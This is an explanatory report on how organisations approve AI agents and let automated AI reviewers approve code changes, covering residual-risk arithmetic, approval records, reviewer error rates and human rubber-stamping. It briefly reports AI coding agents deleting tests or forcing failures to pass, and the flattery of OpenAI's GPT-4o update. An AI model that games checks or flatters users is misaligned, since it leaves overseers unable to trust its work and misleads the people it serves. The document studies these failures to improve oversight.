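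On November 4, the OCC gave its examiners a framework for generative and agentic AI. The framework creates no new requirements for banks, according to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, but one of its examples applies to the retailer. A simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026). The depth of the challenge should depend more on what the agent may do, and whether anyone can undo its actions, than on how advanced the model is.

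### Working out the residual risk

If the refund agent gets through the 1,000 fresh conversations without a wrongful refusal, that doesn't show that it never makes them. An agent that wrongly refused one customer in 2,000 would get the same result 61% of the time, and in production it would wrongly refuse 25 people a day.

The approver needs to know how high the true error rate could be without making a clean result implausible. Call that rate p. The chance that one conversation goes well is 1 − p, so the chance that n independent conversations all go well is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

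(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. At 50,000 conversations a day, it gives the following bounds:

| Conversations with no serious error | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Serious errors a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
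| 1,000 | 0.3% | 150 |
| 7,000 | 0.043% | 21 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 0.5 |

The 1,000 tests are thus compatible with up to 150 wrongful refusals a day. If the retailer then runs a pilot of 1,000 conversations a day for a week and finds none, the bound drops to about 21 a day. These figures are upper bounds rather than forecasts, and the true rate could be far lower. An agent with a rate above the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of producing no wrongful refusals.

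The last row shows how long it takes to gather strong evidence about rare errors. The agent would handle 300,000 conversations in six days of full traffic, but the pilot would need 300 days. An approver who insists on a bound of 1 in 100,000 before launch is probably refusing the launch, even if they don't realise it.

The rule also depends on several assumptions:

- The tests are independent. If an engineer wrote 50 conversations and software reworded each of them 20 times, the retailer might have little more evidence than the original 50 would give. With 50 clean tests, the bound is about 6%, or 2,900 wrongful refusals a day.
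- The tests are representative. A sample from September contains few disputes about Christmas presents, and customers may write differently once they know they are talking to software. The rule is no protection against fraudsters either, since they search for the one wording that works.
- The graders catch every serious error. If they miss half, the bound doubles, and the 1,000 tests would allow 300 errors a day.
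- The agent stays the same. A clean result for prompt 4.2 doesn't apply to prompt 4.3.

The calculation is slightly different when a test finds errors. In the main test, the agent mishandled 30 of 2,000 conversations, or 1.5%. Because of chance variation in the sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 1.0% to 2.1%, so the estimate of 750 mishandled conversations a day could be as low as 500 or as high as 1,050. A single wrongful refusal in the pilot would raise the bound from 21 a day to about 34.

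This arithmetic can't determine whether 21 wrongful refusals a day, or about 7,700 a year, are acceptable. If the graders find that human staff wrongly refuse 40 people a day, the agent is an improvement even at its upper bound. If most of the 21 are people who write poor English, the retailer may have a discrimination problem. If the serious error were giving a customer's home address to a violent former partner, 21 a day would be intolerable however badly the human staff performed.

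The numbers help to determine who may make the decision. Suppose the retailer prices each wrongful refusal at $200, counting the customer's loss and the staff time to put it right. After the 1,000 tests alone, wrongful refusals could cost $30,000 a day on top of the $10,000 in mistaken refunds, well above the delegation's limit of $15,000 for one system. After a clean pilot, the total is about $14,300, just within the limit. With one wrongful refusal in the pilot, it would be about $16,800, and the decision would go to the chief executive. The delegation limits expected costs, and an upper bound is higher than the expected cost, but it is safer to use while the evidence is limited.

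### Approval, conditional approval or refusal

Full approval makes sense when the approver accepts the remaining risk for all of the proposed use. A conditional approval limits the use until someone has finished specified work. After the 1,000 tests, the head of customer operations can't approve the agent for 50,000 conversations a day but can approve the pilot. At the upper bound, the agent would wrongly refuse three of the pilot's 1,000 customers a day. If staff check each refusal before the customer sees it, the risk is lower still and the retailer gets the same evidence.

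NIST allows an official to authorize a system for just long enough to test it in live conditions, before every safeguard is fully in place. The official can restrict the number of users or the hours of use, require extra logging, or permit only the functions that need a live test.

Bank regulators are still working out how to judge such trials. According to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the three agencies behind SR 26-2, has asked for comments on how its examiners can distinguish controlled experiments from badly managed adoption. A fixed end date would be a good first criterion. The refund agent's pilot, for example, stops after seven days and has to produce one number, the count of wrongful refusals.

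Conditional approvals often fail when a deadline passes and nothing happens. If the approver writes "fix the receipt problem by January 29", the engineers can miss the date and the agent keeps running. A better condition is that the agent loses permission to handle receipts on January 29 unless the testers have confirmed the repair. This gives the engineers a reason to finish, and nobody has to volunteer to revoke the permission.

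Under NIST's framework, an official should refuse authorization when the risk is unacceptable and nobody can take immediate steps to reduce it enough. If the system is already running, it has to stop. The official or the designated representative then works with the owner to revise the repair plan. The retailer should also state what result would change the decision, such as no wrongful refusal in 7,000 new conversations, so that the team has a specific goal rather than just hearing "not ready yet".

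### When the numbers and the testers disagree

The hardest decisions come when the measurements look good but experienced people are uneasy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one such decision, about an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT.

The update had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions, seemed to like it. Some of the experienced staff who talk to each new OpenAI model before launch felt that this one's behaviour was slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and didn't specifically report sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI's staff had discussed that risk for some time, but none of the company's pre-launch tests measured it.

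OpenAI had favourable numbers but uneasy testers, and it launched the update because of the positive signals from users. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, it was clear that something was wrong. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

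The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The test then measured, among other things, whether users gave the model a thumbs-up. A model that had learned to please users was likely to do well on that measure, so the test couldn't independently check whether it had gone too far in pleasing them.

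In the bank regulators' terms, the testers had the expertise but not the standing. OpenAI's new launch rules were meant to give their findings more influence on launch decisions. The company committed to explicitly approving a model's behaviour before each launch. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy and, in some cases, an early trial for users who volunteer.

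This is OpenAI's account of its own mistake, written a week after the launch. It doesn't identify who made the decision or give figures on how often testers have had doubts about an update that proved harmless. If that happens often, a rule that any doubt blocks a launch would stop many good releases. A more workable rule would delay the launch until someone has tested the doubt. If a reviewer feels that the refund agent is "a bit short with people", the retailer could have staff compare 100 of its refusals with 100 written by human colleagues, which would take a day or two. The approver could then proceed, knowing what the reviewer had noticed.

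### The approval record

The record brings all of this together in a document that someone can read in five minutes. For the refund agent, it might look like this (the names, dates and figures are invented):

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Record | CO-2026-014, signed October 28, 2026 |
| Decision | Approved for production; replaces the pilot approval, CO-2026-011 |
| Scope | The attached scope statement, clauses 1 to 9 |
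| Criteria | Assessment plan, which the approver signed on September 7, before testing began |
| Test results | Report of October 2: 1,970 of 2,000 conversations handled correctly; no wrongful refusal in 1,000 others |
| Pilot results | Report of October 21: no wrongful refusal and two mistaken refunds in 7,000 conversations |
| Failed attempts | Prompt 4.1 wrongly refused two customers in 1,000 on September 18; report attached |
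| Challenge | The head of fraud prevention objected on October 23 that no test covered the Christmas season |
| Approver's answer | Staff will grade 1,000 conversations a day, instead of 200, from December 1 to January 15 |
| Residual risk accepted | Mistaken refunds of up to $10,000 a day; up to 21 wrongful refusals a day, priced at $4,300 |
| Unresolved faults | The agent misreads handwritten receipts. A person handles them until the testers confirm a repair, due January 29, 2027 |
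| Duration | November 1, 2026 to April 30, 2027, or until the model changes |
| Review triggers | Mistaken refunds above $10,000 in a day; three wrongful refusals in any 1,400 graded conversations |
| Authority | The chief executive's delegation of July 1, 2026. This system uses $14,300 of the $15,000 limit; all approved systems together use $31,000 of $40,000 |
| Approver | Joan Pruitt, head of customer operations; digital signature |

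The two mistaken refunds in the pilot support the $10,000 figure, which was only an assumption until then. Applying the same method as before to the pilot result gives an upper bound of about 45 mistaken refunds a day, or $9,000 if every one reached the $200 limit.

The objection from fraud prevention is perhaps the most useful entry for a later reader. If refusals go wrong in December, the record will show that the approver knew about the gap and what she did about it. When a record contains no objections, an outsider can't tell whether the agent was excellent or nobody looked hard.

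An auditor, an insurer or a partner company may need to check the record without relying on the team that runs the agent. NIST has agencies protect their packages, because the files describe weaknesses that attackers could use, so an outsider may have to read the evidence at the retailer's office or under a confidentiality agreement. The check could go as follows:

1. Confirm that the approver signed. Get the record from the retailer's central register and check the digital signature, which NIST suggests as a way to establish that a decision document is authentic. If in doubt, call Pruitt through the company's main switchboard.
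2. Trace the authority. Ask the chief executive's office for the delegation, and check that it was in force on October 28 and covers this kind of system. Add up the other approvals to see whether the total really is $31,000. If Pruitt lacked the authority, there is no need to go further.
3. Match the evidence to the system. The test reports should predate the signature and name the same model, prompt and tools as the scope statement. A retailer that wants to make this easy can put a hash of each report in the record. A hash is a short code that software computes from a file, and it changes if anyone edits the file.
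4. Redo an important calculation. Three divided by 7,000, times 50,000, is about 21. If the record had given 2, either someone made a slip or the approver accepted a risk ten times larger than she thought.
5. Compare the scope statement with the live settings. If the agent now runs on prompt 4.4, the approval may be perfectly valid but doesn't cover the agent that customers are talking to.
6. Try the conditions. Attempt a refund of $201 on a test order, and ask for the grading sheets from a day in December that the retailer didn't choose.
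7. Look for anything that has happened since October 28. The supplier may have changed the model, a review trigger may have gone off, or Pruitt may have left her post. Ask as well for the testers' confirmation of the receipt repair. If it is missing after January 29, check that a person is still handling the receipts.

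## What an automated reviewer's approval amounts to

Joan Pruitt's signature covers version 4 of the refund agent as it stood in October. Most later changes will be much smaller, and the retailer may want software to approve some of them. The retailer keeps the agent's prompt, tool settings and limits as files in a code repository. To change a file, an engineer opens a pull request, a proposed change that people or programs can review before it merges into the main version. If merged changes go live automatically, permission to merge a change is also permission to put it into production.

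Suppose an engineer at a retailer proposes prompt 4.3 on a Friday evening, a language model marks it as approved, and by Saturday morning the retailer is using it to answer customers. Whether anyone at the retailer approved the prompt depends on what the model checked and on who decided that its approval was enough to put the prompt into production.

### What a pass shows

The simplest automated gates apply fixed rules, such as "the refund limit is $200 or less" or "no file contains a password". A pass shows that the condition held, and anyone can repeat the check and get the same result. The gate doesn't check anything the rules don't cover. If an engineer changes the payment code so that the limit applies to each item instead of each refund, the setting is still $200 and the gate passes, but a customer who returns five items can now receive $1,000.

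Some fixed rules check for human review. On GitHub, where many companies store and review their code, a company can require two reviews from its security team before a change to its login files merges (GitHub, *Required reviewer rule is now generally available*, 2026). A pass shows that two members of the team clicked "approve".

Whoever writes a change can sometimes also alter the checks it must pass. AI coding agents may get failing work through by deleting tests or adding a command that turns a failure into a pass, according to a GitHub guide from May summarised in @IT's *AIが書いたコード「問題なさそう」こそ本当は危ない GitHubが警告する“地雷”の正体* (2026). A passing result is much weaker evidence if the same pull request changed the tests.

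A statistical gate compares a test score with a threshold. The retailer's assessment plan first requires the agent to handle at least 98% of 2,000 past conversations correctly, which allows up to 40 mistakes. This requirement becomes a statistical gate if software applies it automatically. If the conversations are a random sample, an agent with a true accuracy of 97.5% would still pass about 8% of the time, while one with a true accuracy of 98.5% would fail about 3% of the time. The score also doesn't show where the mistakes fall. If 80 of the conversations include a photo of damaged goods, the agent could mishandle half of those and still pass, provided it got everything else right.

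A language-model reviewer reads the change, often along with related files, and writes comments and a verdict. Its great advantage over a fixed rule is that it may notice problems nobody wrote a rule for, such as the refund limit now applying to each item. But a pass shows only that this model, with these instructions and these files, reported no serious fault on this run. Another run may end differently. For this reason, *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, a January study of models that sort the warnings from rule-based code checkers, recommends a majority vote over several runs.

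The reviewer may also have skipped part of the change. In April, GitHub's documentation listed several kinds of file that its AI reviewer, Copilot, doesn't examine, including dependency files, which list the outside software that a program uses. Since June, administrators have also been able to hide chosen parts of a repository from Copilot (GitHub, 2026). A reviewer that sees only the repository also can't apply knowledge that people keep elsewhere. If the retailer learned last Christmas not to promise delivery dates for gift cards, but never recorded this in the repository, the reviewer may approve a prompt that promises them.

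### The power to comment, block or approve

If an automated reviewer can only comment, people still decide. Its false alarms take some of their time, and a fault it misses is one they might have missed anyway. A reviewer that can block changes may delay good ones, but it can't release a bad one. If its approval can replace a person's, a fault it misses can reach customers without anyone having read the change.

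A feature's name doesn't always show what it has the power to do. In November, Anthropic launched Claude Ship, a set of agents that review, repair and approve pull requests. One of them, Claude Approvals, follows a policy the team writes and keeps in its repository, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026). A team can require approval from Claude Approvals before a change merges. If the team also requires a person's approval, Claude Approvals can block a change but can't clear it to merge on its own. If the team doesn't require one, and GitHub's automatic merging is on, a change can merge without human involvement, as The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026) reports from the product's documentation. An auditor therefore has to read the repository's merge rules as well as the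 approval policy.

Anthropic advises most customers to start in an observe-only mode, in which the software reports what it would have approved. The code-review company cubic offers a similar "shadow mode". In either mode, a team can compare the software's verdicts with its own before letting them take effect.

Software can also approve an agent's individual actions while it works. Anthropic describes the auto mode of its coding tool as delegating approvals to classifiers, which are models that sort actions into permitted and blocked. The classifiers are meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the tool goes back to asking the user, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. "Delegating" is a loose word for this, because a classifier holds no office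 and the user is relying on a filter they have set up.

### How GitHub Copilot's comments became approvals

In August 2025, GitHub's documentation said that Copilot always left its review as a comment, which couldn't satisfy a rule requiring an approval or block a merge. GitHub defended this arrangement in a 2025 essay, *Code review in the age of AI*, and promised in the subtitle that developers would "always own the merge button". The essay says that GitHub's original merge button stayed off until at least one other developer had approved the change. It also says that the developer who presses the button is accountable for the code, even if a model wrote part of it.

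The number of automated reviews grew about tenfold in less than a year. By May 2026, Copilot had carried out more than 60 million, and agents took part in over a fifth of all code reviews on GitHub. In a guide that month, GitHub still told teams to use automated review as a filter before human review, not as a replacement for it. In August, GitHub extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests opened by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent (GitHub, 2026).

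GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* announced two separate features on September 1, 2026. Every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve. This assessment has no effect on merging. If an administrator turns on the second feature, Copilot can also submit an approval, which satisfies the repository's review requirement in the same way as a teammate's. Approvals are off by default. GitHub released them as a public preview and may still change how they work.

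Administrators control Copilot's approvals at three levels. An enterprise administrator can keep them off everywhere or let each organisation decide. An organisation's administrator can turn them on or off for all repositories, enable them for some, or leave the choice to each repository's administrator. A repository's administrator can turn them on or off and choose the file paths where Copilot may approve changes. The retailer could let Copilot approve changes to its help pages, for example, but not to the payment code.

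If the author edits a change after Copilot has approved it, GitHub cancels the approval, as it does with a person's. Somebody then has to request another review, unless the repository is set to request one automatically, according to GitHub's documentation. This stops an author from getting a harmless change approved and then adding a harmful one. But only edits in the pull request cancel the approval, so it still stands if the returns policy changes the day after Copilot approves prompt 4.3.

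The effect of Copilot's approval depends on how many approvals a repository requires. If the retailer requires one and turns on Copilot's approvals, the author and Copilot are enough to merge a change. The author can press the merge button, so no second person has to agree, which removes the separation of duties that person provided. If the retailer requires two, a second person still has to agree, because Copilot's approval counts as only one.

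### Exceptions for low-risk changes

Camunda, which makes software for automating business processes, publishes a narrower rule for one of its code repositories. By default, another person must review each pull request, but Camunda's *Monorepo DevOps Team Processes* exempts low-risk changes that an AI has already reviewed. The low-risk changes it lists are certain repairs to the automated test and release jobs, configuration changes, documentation, adjustments to internal tools, and corrections of errors and typos. Every other change needs a second person's review, especially if it affects production or business logic.

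Camunda has decided that the author of a low-risk change may go ahead alone after seeing an AI review. Its rule doesn't require a favourable verdict, so the AI reviewer doesn't approve the change. The rule's weak point is that it doesn't specify who judges whether a change is low-risk. If the author does, an optimistic author can avoid review by a second person.

The retailer shouldn't copy the list as is. Raising the refund limit from $200 to $1,000 is a configuration change, and correcting a "typo" in the prompt could turn "refundable" into "non-refundable". Camunda's rule mentions business logic, so it probably covers both changes, but the author would have to notice that it applied.

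Some products let software classify changes by risk. Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, has approval agents that can rate the risk of a change and may not approve anything above a maximum the team sets, according to a copy of its documentation on Tech Dev Notes (2026). This is more flexible than a list of file paths, because a one-word edit to a prompt can matter more than a thousand new lines of help text. But the agent's own rating determines whether it may approve the change, so if it rates a dangerous change as minor, the limit won't stop it from approving that change.

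Anthropic's developers reportedly sort their changes by risk into groups that need zero, one or two human approvals. *Anthropic launches Claude Ship to let AI agents approve code* (Spargo, 2026), an article written with AI assistance, gives updates to written instructions as an example of changes that may need none. It also reports that a person remains accountable for every change the Claude Code team releases. At the retailer, written instructions such as prompt 4.2 belong in a higher-risk group, because they help determine who gets a refund.

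### Whose decision is it?

One view is that the administrator who turned on the setting approved a class of changes in advance. On this view, prompt 4.3 was approved on the day somebody decided that Copilot could approve prompts. The FDA's predetermined plans likewise permit future changes that meet agreed tests, and Pruitt herself accepted up to $10,000 a day in mistaken refunds without knowing which customers would receive them. Organisations couldn't function if someone had to accept every risk individually.

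The opposing view is that nobody has accepted the risk of prompt 4.3. The administrator didn't know it would exist, and the engineer wrote it and wants it released. Suppose it falsely tells customers that the retailer never refunds sale items. No one considered whether the retailer should take that risk, and Pruitt would have refused if asked.

Like the 98% threshold in the model registry, the setting counts as an approval only if the person who chose it had the authority to give one. An administrator on GitHub is often an engineer who looks after the company's tools and has no such authority. GitHub's three levels of administration can make this worse. If the enterprise administrator lets each organisation decide, and the organisation's administrator lets each repository decide, an engineer can turn the setting on without either administrator having approved anything.

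The definition of the class also matters, because one such as "everything in the folder called prompts" gives the location of the changes without indicating what they might do. To accept the risk of a class, an approver needs some idea of how many harmful changes it will contain, how many of those the reviewer will miss, and how much damage each could cause.

Even with those figures, advance approval suits some risks better than others. The total cost of mistaken refunds is fairly predictable, because there are many of them and none can exceed $200. A bad prompt, however, affects every conversation that uses it until someone notices. An approver who accepts an average of one bad prompt a year may get one that costs the retailer a few hundred dollars or one that misleads 50,000 customers a day for a week.

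So the administrator's setting can carry out a valid approval if someone with the authority defined the class by its possible effects, had evidence about the reviewer and accepted the remaining risk in writing. Otherwise prompt 4.3 is in production without approval, even if Copilot's verdict was correct. An auditor who finds an approval from Copilot should ask for the document that authorized the setting.

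The auditor also has to establish whether a person or a program gave each approval. Charlie Labs, which makes a coding agent, warns its customers that when an agent uses a person's account, its actions on GitHub are indistinguishable from that person's. The company advises them to keep agents off the teams that must approve changes and to protect their staff's login details.

### Why software can't answer for an approval

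Accountability in the ordinary sense requires someone who holds a position, can suffer consequences and can explain the decision later. Copilot has no position at the retailer, and nobody can fine or dismiss it. The retailer can turn it off, which may prevent further mistakes, but the prospect of being turned off doesn't make Copilot review the next change more carefully. A framework that forbids officials to delegate the acceptance of risk even to a deputy can hardly let them delegate it to a program.

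A language model can't reliably answer for its past decisions, even though it can produce an explanation on request. If someone asks in March why it approved a prompt in November, the supplier may have replaced the model by then. Even the same model would be writing a new explanation rather than recalling its reasons. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a study of language models that review the code for computer chips, advises teams to treat a reviewer's explanations as claims to verify. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot doesn't see or respond to people's replies to its review comments.

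The law generally treats the actions of software as those of the person or company using it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in 2024, the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, but its reasoning is conventional. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, software can form a contract for a company even if nobody there knew the terms. Australian statutes that let computers make official decisions commonly treat those decisions as made by the responsible official.

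If prompt 4.3 wrongly refuses refunds, customers can hold the retailer to account, and the retailer can't blame Copilot. It would probably struggle to blame the supplier too. ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* reports Anthropic's warning that Claude Ship "may miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues". Microsoft's *Examine the GitHub Copilot code review features* tells users to supplement Copilot's feedback with a human review.

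Legal attribution determines which company has to pay, but not who inside it accepted the risk. Air Canada was liable whether or not a vice-president had signed off on the chatbot. The retailer has to decide for itself who accepts the risk before anything goes wrong.

### How often the reviewers are wrong

GitHub tested two models as code reviewers, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on 219 proposed changes from open-source projects, with a budget of $3 per review. According to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026), the best setup with one model caught 61.3% of the critical bugs, and the two models together caught 66.2%, still missing about a third.

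GitHub used these tests and live experiments to develop three levels of review, called Lite, Balanced and Max. It tried Lite and Balanced on 1.4 million pull requests, and Max on 30,000 reviews inside GitHub and Microsoft.

| Level | Reviewers | Estimated share of issues caught | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | Four, which vote | 57% | $0.19 | About 4 minutes |
| Balanced | Three, plus one that checks their findings | 61% | $1.18 | About 4 minutes |
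| Max | Eight across three models, plus one that checks and combines their findings | 67% | $7.90 | 12 minutes |

Max costs about 40 times as much as Lite and catches ten percentage points more. The shares are GitHub's own estimates, and they can't be exact because some of the faults that reviews missed in live code are still undiscovered. They also measure comments rather than approvals. A reviewer that finds one of two faults in a change may still refuse to approve it, so fewer bad changes might get through than the table suggests. GitHub's announcement of Copilot's approvals gives no error rate for them.

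False alarms are common as well. Even at the Balanced level, which did best on this measure, about a quarter of the comments didn't point to real issues. *RTLReviewBench* found that models reviewing chip code rarely missed bugs but routinely rejected correct code. Asking for the reasoning before the verdict improved the results more than any other change the researchers observed. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models also tend to overcorrect when judging whether code meets its stated requirements. A team whose reviewer keeps objecting to good work will be tempted to loosen the reviewer's instructions, which may let more faults through.

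*RTLReviewBench* found that testing AI reviewers on artificial faults, which a program inserts into working code, hid their tendency to miss real ones. It recommends testing with real defects where possible. The retailer could follow this advice by testing a reviewer on old prompts that caused trouble, rather than on prompts deliberately broken for the test.

Automated reviewers also make mistakes when a change goes through several rounds of review. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) classified language models' mistakes in such reviews. The most common cause, at 25.1%, was forgetting a fault that an earlier round had found but nobody had fully repaired. Another 15.2% came from assuming too readily that a repair had worked. These mistakes matter for approvals because GitHub cancels Copilot's approval after each new edit, so a difficult change may need many rounds. Spargo reports that one change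 at Anthropic went through more than 50 rounds of automated review and repair overnight before its developer stopped the process.

Anthropic offers some evidence from actual use. Between June and September, its Claude Code team more than doubled the number of pull requests it merged, and the share that developers later reversed fell by more than 40%. This is encouraging, but automated review was only one layer of the team's process, and The Tech Portal notes that nobody has independently checked the figures. If merges exactly doubled and the share reversed fell by exactly 40%, the number of reversals would still have risen by a fifth. The count of reversals also leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed.

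Someone who wants a bad change approved may also try to manipulate the reviewer, and the reviewer's accuracy on ordinary changes doesn't show how often that would work.

### Two reviewers with the same blind spots

Suppose engineers at the retailer propose 1,000 changes, of which 20 are harmful. The reviewer catches 80% of the harmful changes and wrongly blocks 5% of the good ones. It therefore blocks 16 harmful changes and 49 good ones, and approves 4 harmful changes and 931 good ones. Although the reviewer seems accurate, about three-quarters of the changes it blocks are good. Overall accuracy can mislead here because software that approved every change would be right 98% of the time.

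The retailer could add a second reviewer and merge only changes that both approve. If the second reviewer is equally good and makes its mistakes independently, it catches 80% of the 4 changes the first one missed, which leaves about 1. If it has the same blind spots as the first, all 4 go live with two approvals each.

| Reviewers | Harmful changes that pass | Good changes that pass |
|---|---|---|
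| One | 4 | 931 |
| Two independent reviewers; both must pass the change | 0.8 | 884 |
| Two reviewers that make the same mistakes | 4 | 931 |
| Three independent reviewers; two objections block the change | 2.1 | 973 |

A vote among three independent reviewers would be a good compromise, since it halves the number of harmful changes that pass and blocks only 7 good ones. But a vote can discard a real fault that only one reviewer spots. Copilot's Lite level, for example, publishes a finding only if enough of its four reviewers report it.

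Real reviewers are neither fully independent nor identical, and GitHub's test suggests that they miss many of the same bugs. Two reviewers that each caught 61.3% of the critical bugs and made independent mistakes would together catch about 85%. GitHub's two models caught 66.2%, so adding a different model removed only about an eighth of the misses. The comparison is rough, since both setups had the same $3 budget and two models may each have had less time than one.

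Agreement among many copies of a model can be almost no evidence that they are right. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports that more than 80 AI agents, including some assigned to attack the claim, unanimously agreed that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had a security flaw. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist. If each of 80 agents had independently had a 50% chance of being fooled, the chance of fooling them all would have been less than one in a trillion trillion, which suggests that their errors were not independent. This was a false alarm, but a shared misunderstanding could just as easily lead agents to approve a harmful change. *RTLReviewBench* advises teams to combine different models, or to settle disagreements by running the code in a simulator, instead of asking one model repeatedly.

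The problem may be worse if the reviewer and the author are the same model. Since February, Copilot's coding agent has used Copilot's review feature to check its work before opening a pull request, according to @IT's *「AIが書いたコードはAIにレビューさせる」 GitHub Copilot コーディングエージェントがアップデート* (2026). Copilot can then review the pull request again, and GitHub's announcement of approvals does not exclude changes that Copilot wrote. In its 2025 essay, GitHub argued that language models are particularly good at catching the kinds of mistakes that language models make. That seems plausible for a forgotten check or an unused variable. But a model that misread the returns policy when writing prompt 4.3 will probably misread it in the same way when reviewing the prompt. It might also be lenient towards writing that resembles its own.

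GitHub's test compared different reviewers, not different authors, so it doesn't show whether a reviewer misses more faults from some authors than from others. The retailer could find out by collecting real faults made by the reviewing model, a different model and its own engineers, and comparing how often the reviewer misses each kind. To choose a second reviewer, it should test candidates only on faults that the first one missed. If the second reviewer misses half of those, 2 of the 4 harmful changes will get past both.

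### A standing approval for small changes

Pruitt could use these estimates to decide which changes Copilot may approve. Suppose engineers make 250 small edits to the agent's greetings and delivery answers before her approval of the agent ends on April 30. If 2% are harmful and Copilot catches 80% of those, one harmful edit will go live. If that edit costs $2,000 a day and staff take a week to notice it, the retailer loses $14,000, or about $77 a day over the six months. Her delegation has $700 a day left for this system, so she can accept that risk.

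If the class also included refund rules, the one harmful edit that got through could be much worse. At $50,000 a day for a week, it would cost $350,000, or about $1,900 a day over the same period. That is more than she may accept, so those changes still need their own decision. For the smaller class, she could amend clause 2 of the scope statement and sign something like this:

> Until April 30, 2027, Copilot's approval may replace a second person's for changes to the wording of greetings and delivery answers, if the changed prompt also passes the test on 2,000 conversations. A person must approve any change to refund rules, tools, limits, tests, dependency files or Copilot's own instructions. Staff will read ten of the approved changes each month. This permission ends if they find a harmful change, or if GitHub changes the models that Copilot uses for reviews.

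The retailer would have to keep the greetings and delivery answers in separate files, because GitHub limits Copilot's approvals by file path. It would also need a way to learn when GitHub changes the reviewer.

Under the chief executive's delegation, Pruitt may not pass on her authority, and this permission doesn't pass it on. She has decided which changes may go live, and she is responsible for the harmful change she expects Copilot to miss.

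## When a human signature adds something

Pruitt lets Copilot approve edits to greetings, but she wants a person to approve changes to the refund rules. She is assuming that a person will notice what Copilot misses, but people often approve things they have barely read.

### How closely people read

Engineers often approve a colleague's change with "LGTM", short for "looks good to me", and researchers call a superficial review an "LGTM smell". *Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews* (Gön, Yetistiren and Tüzün, 2024) found that the review contained no comment in 64.7% of the pull requests it examined from five large software projects.

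When the researchers examined reviews by hand, they found the smell 3.5 times as often in the silent ones, though a silent approval doesn't prove inattention, since a good small change may leave nothing to say. Developers were also more likely to make further edits after a silent approval, so part of what they merged had no approval. The study found no significant difference in how often people reopened the related issues, a possible sign of a failed repair. It is therefore good evidence that superficial review is common, but much weaker evidence that it does damage.

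Reviewers have less time for each change as AI writes more of the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. Ten months later, the company had roughly reached that goal and attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI, based on its own labels. The number of pull requests had grown by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

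| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Only a silent human approval | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

Combined with the growth in volume, these shares imply that people commented on roughly two-thirds more changes than before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

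The share of changes that engineers later reversed didn't rise. Perhaps the lost human reviews had been catching little, or the automated reviewers made up for their loss. But reversals are a crude measure, as He and colleagues acknowledge, because they miss undiscovered defects and code that has become harder to maintain. The result is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality at one company that was unusually keen on AI, though it can't rule out slower damage.

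Open-source projects show a similar but less consistent pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the repositories of 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes with no trace of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with a trace of AI, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. This suggests the difference depends more on who uses AI than on how reviewers treat its code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review. Among these, pull requests from contributors with little ownership of the code got through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. The pattern was reversed for work done without AI.

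### Permission prompts and automation bias

A coding agent may ask its user for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic, users of its coding tool, Claude Code, approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. The high approval rate for commands could be reasonable, since most commands are harmless. Plans arrive less often and are about what the user wants, so it's easier to have an opinion on them. The two rates don't measure the same thing, because a user may reject a safe plan out of taste.

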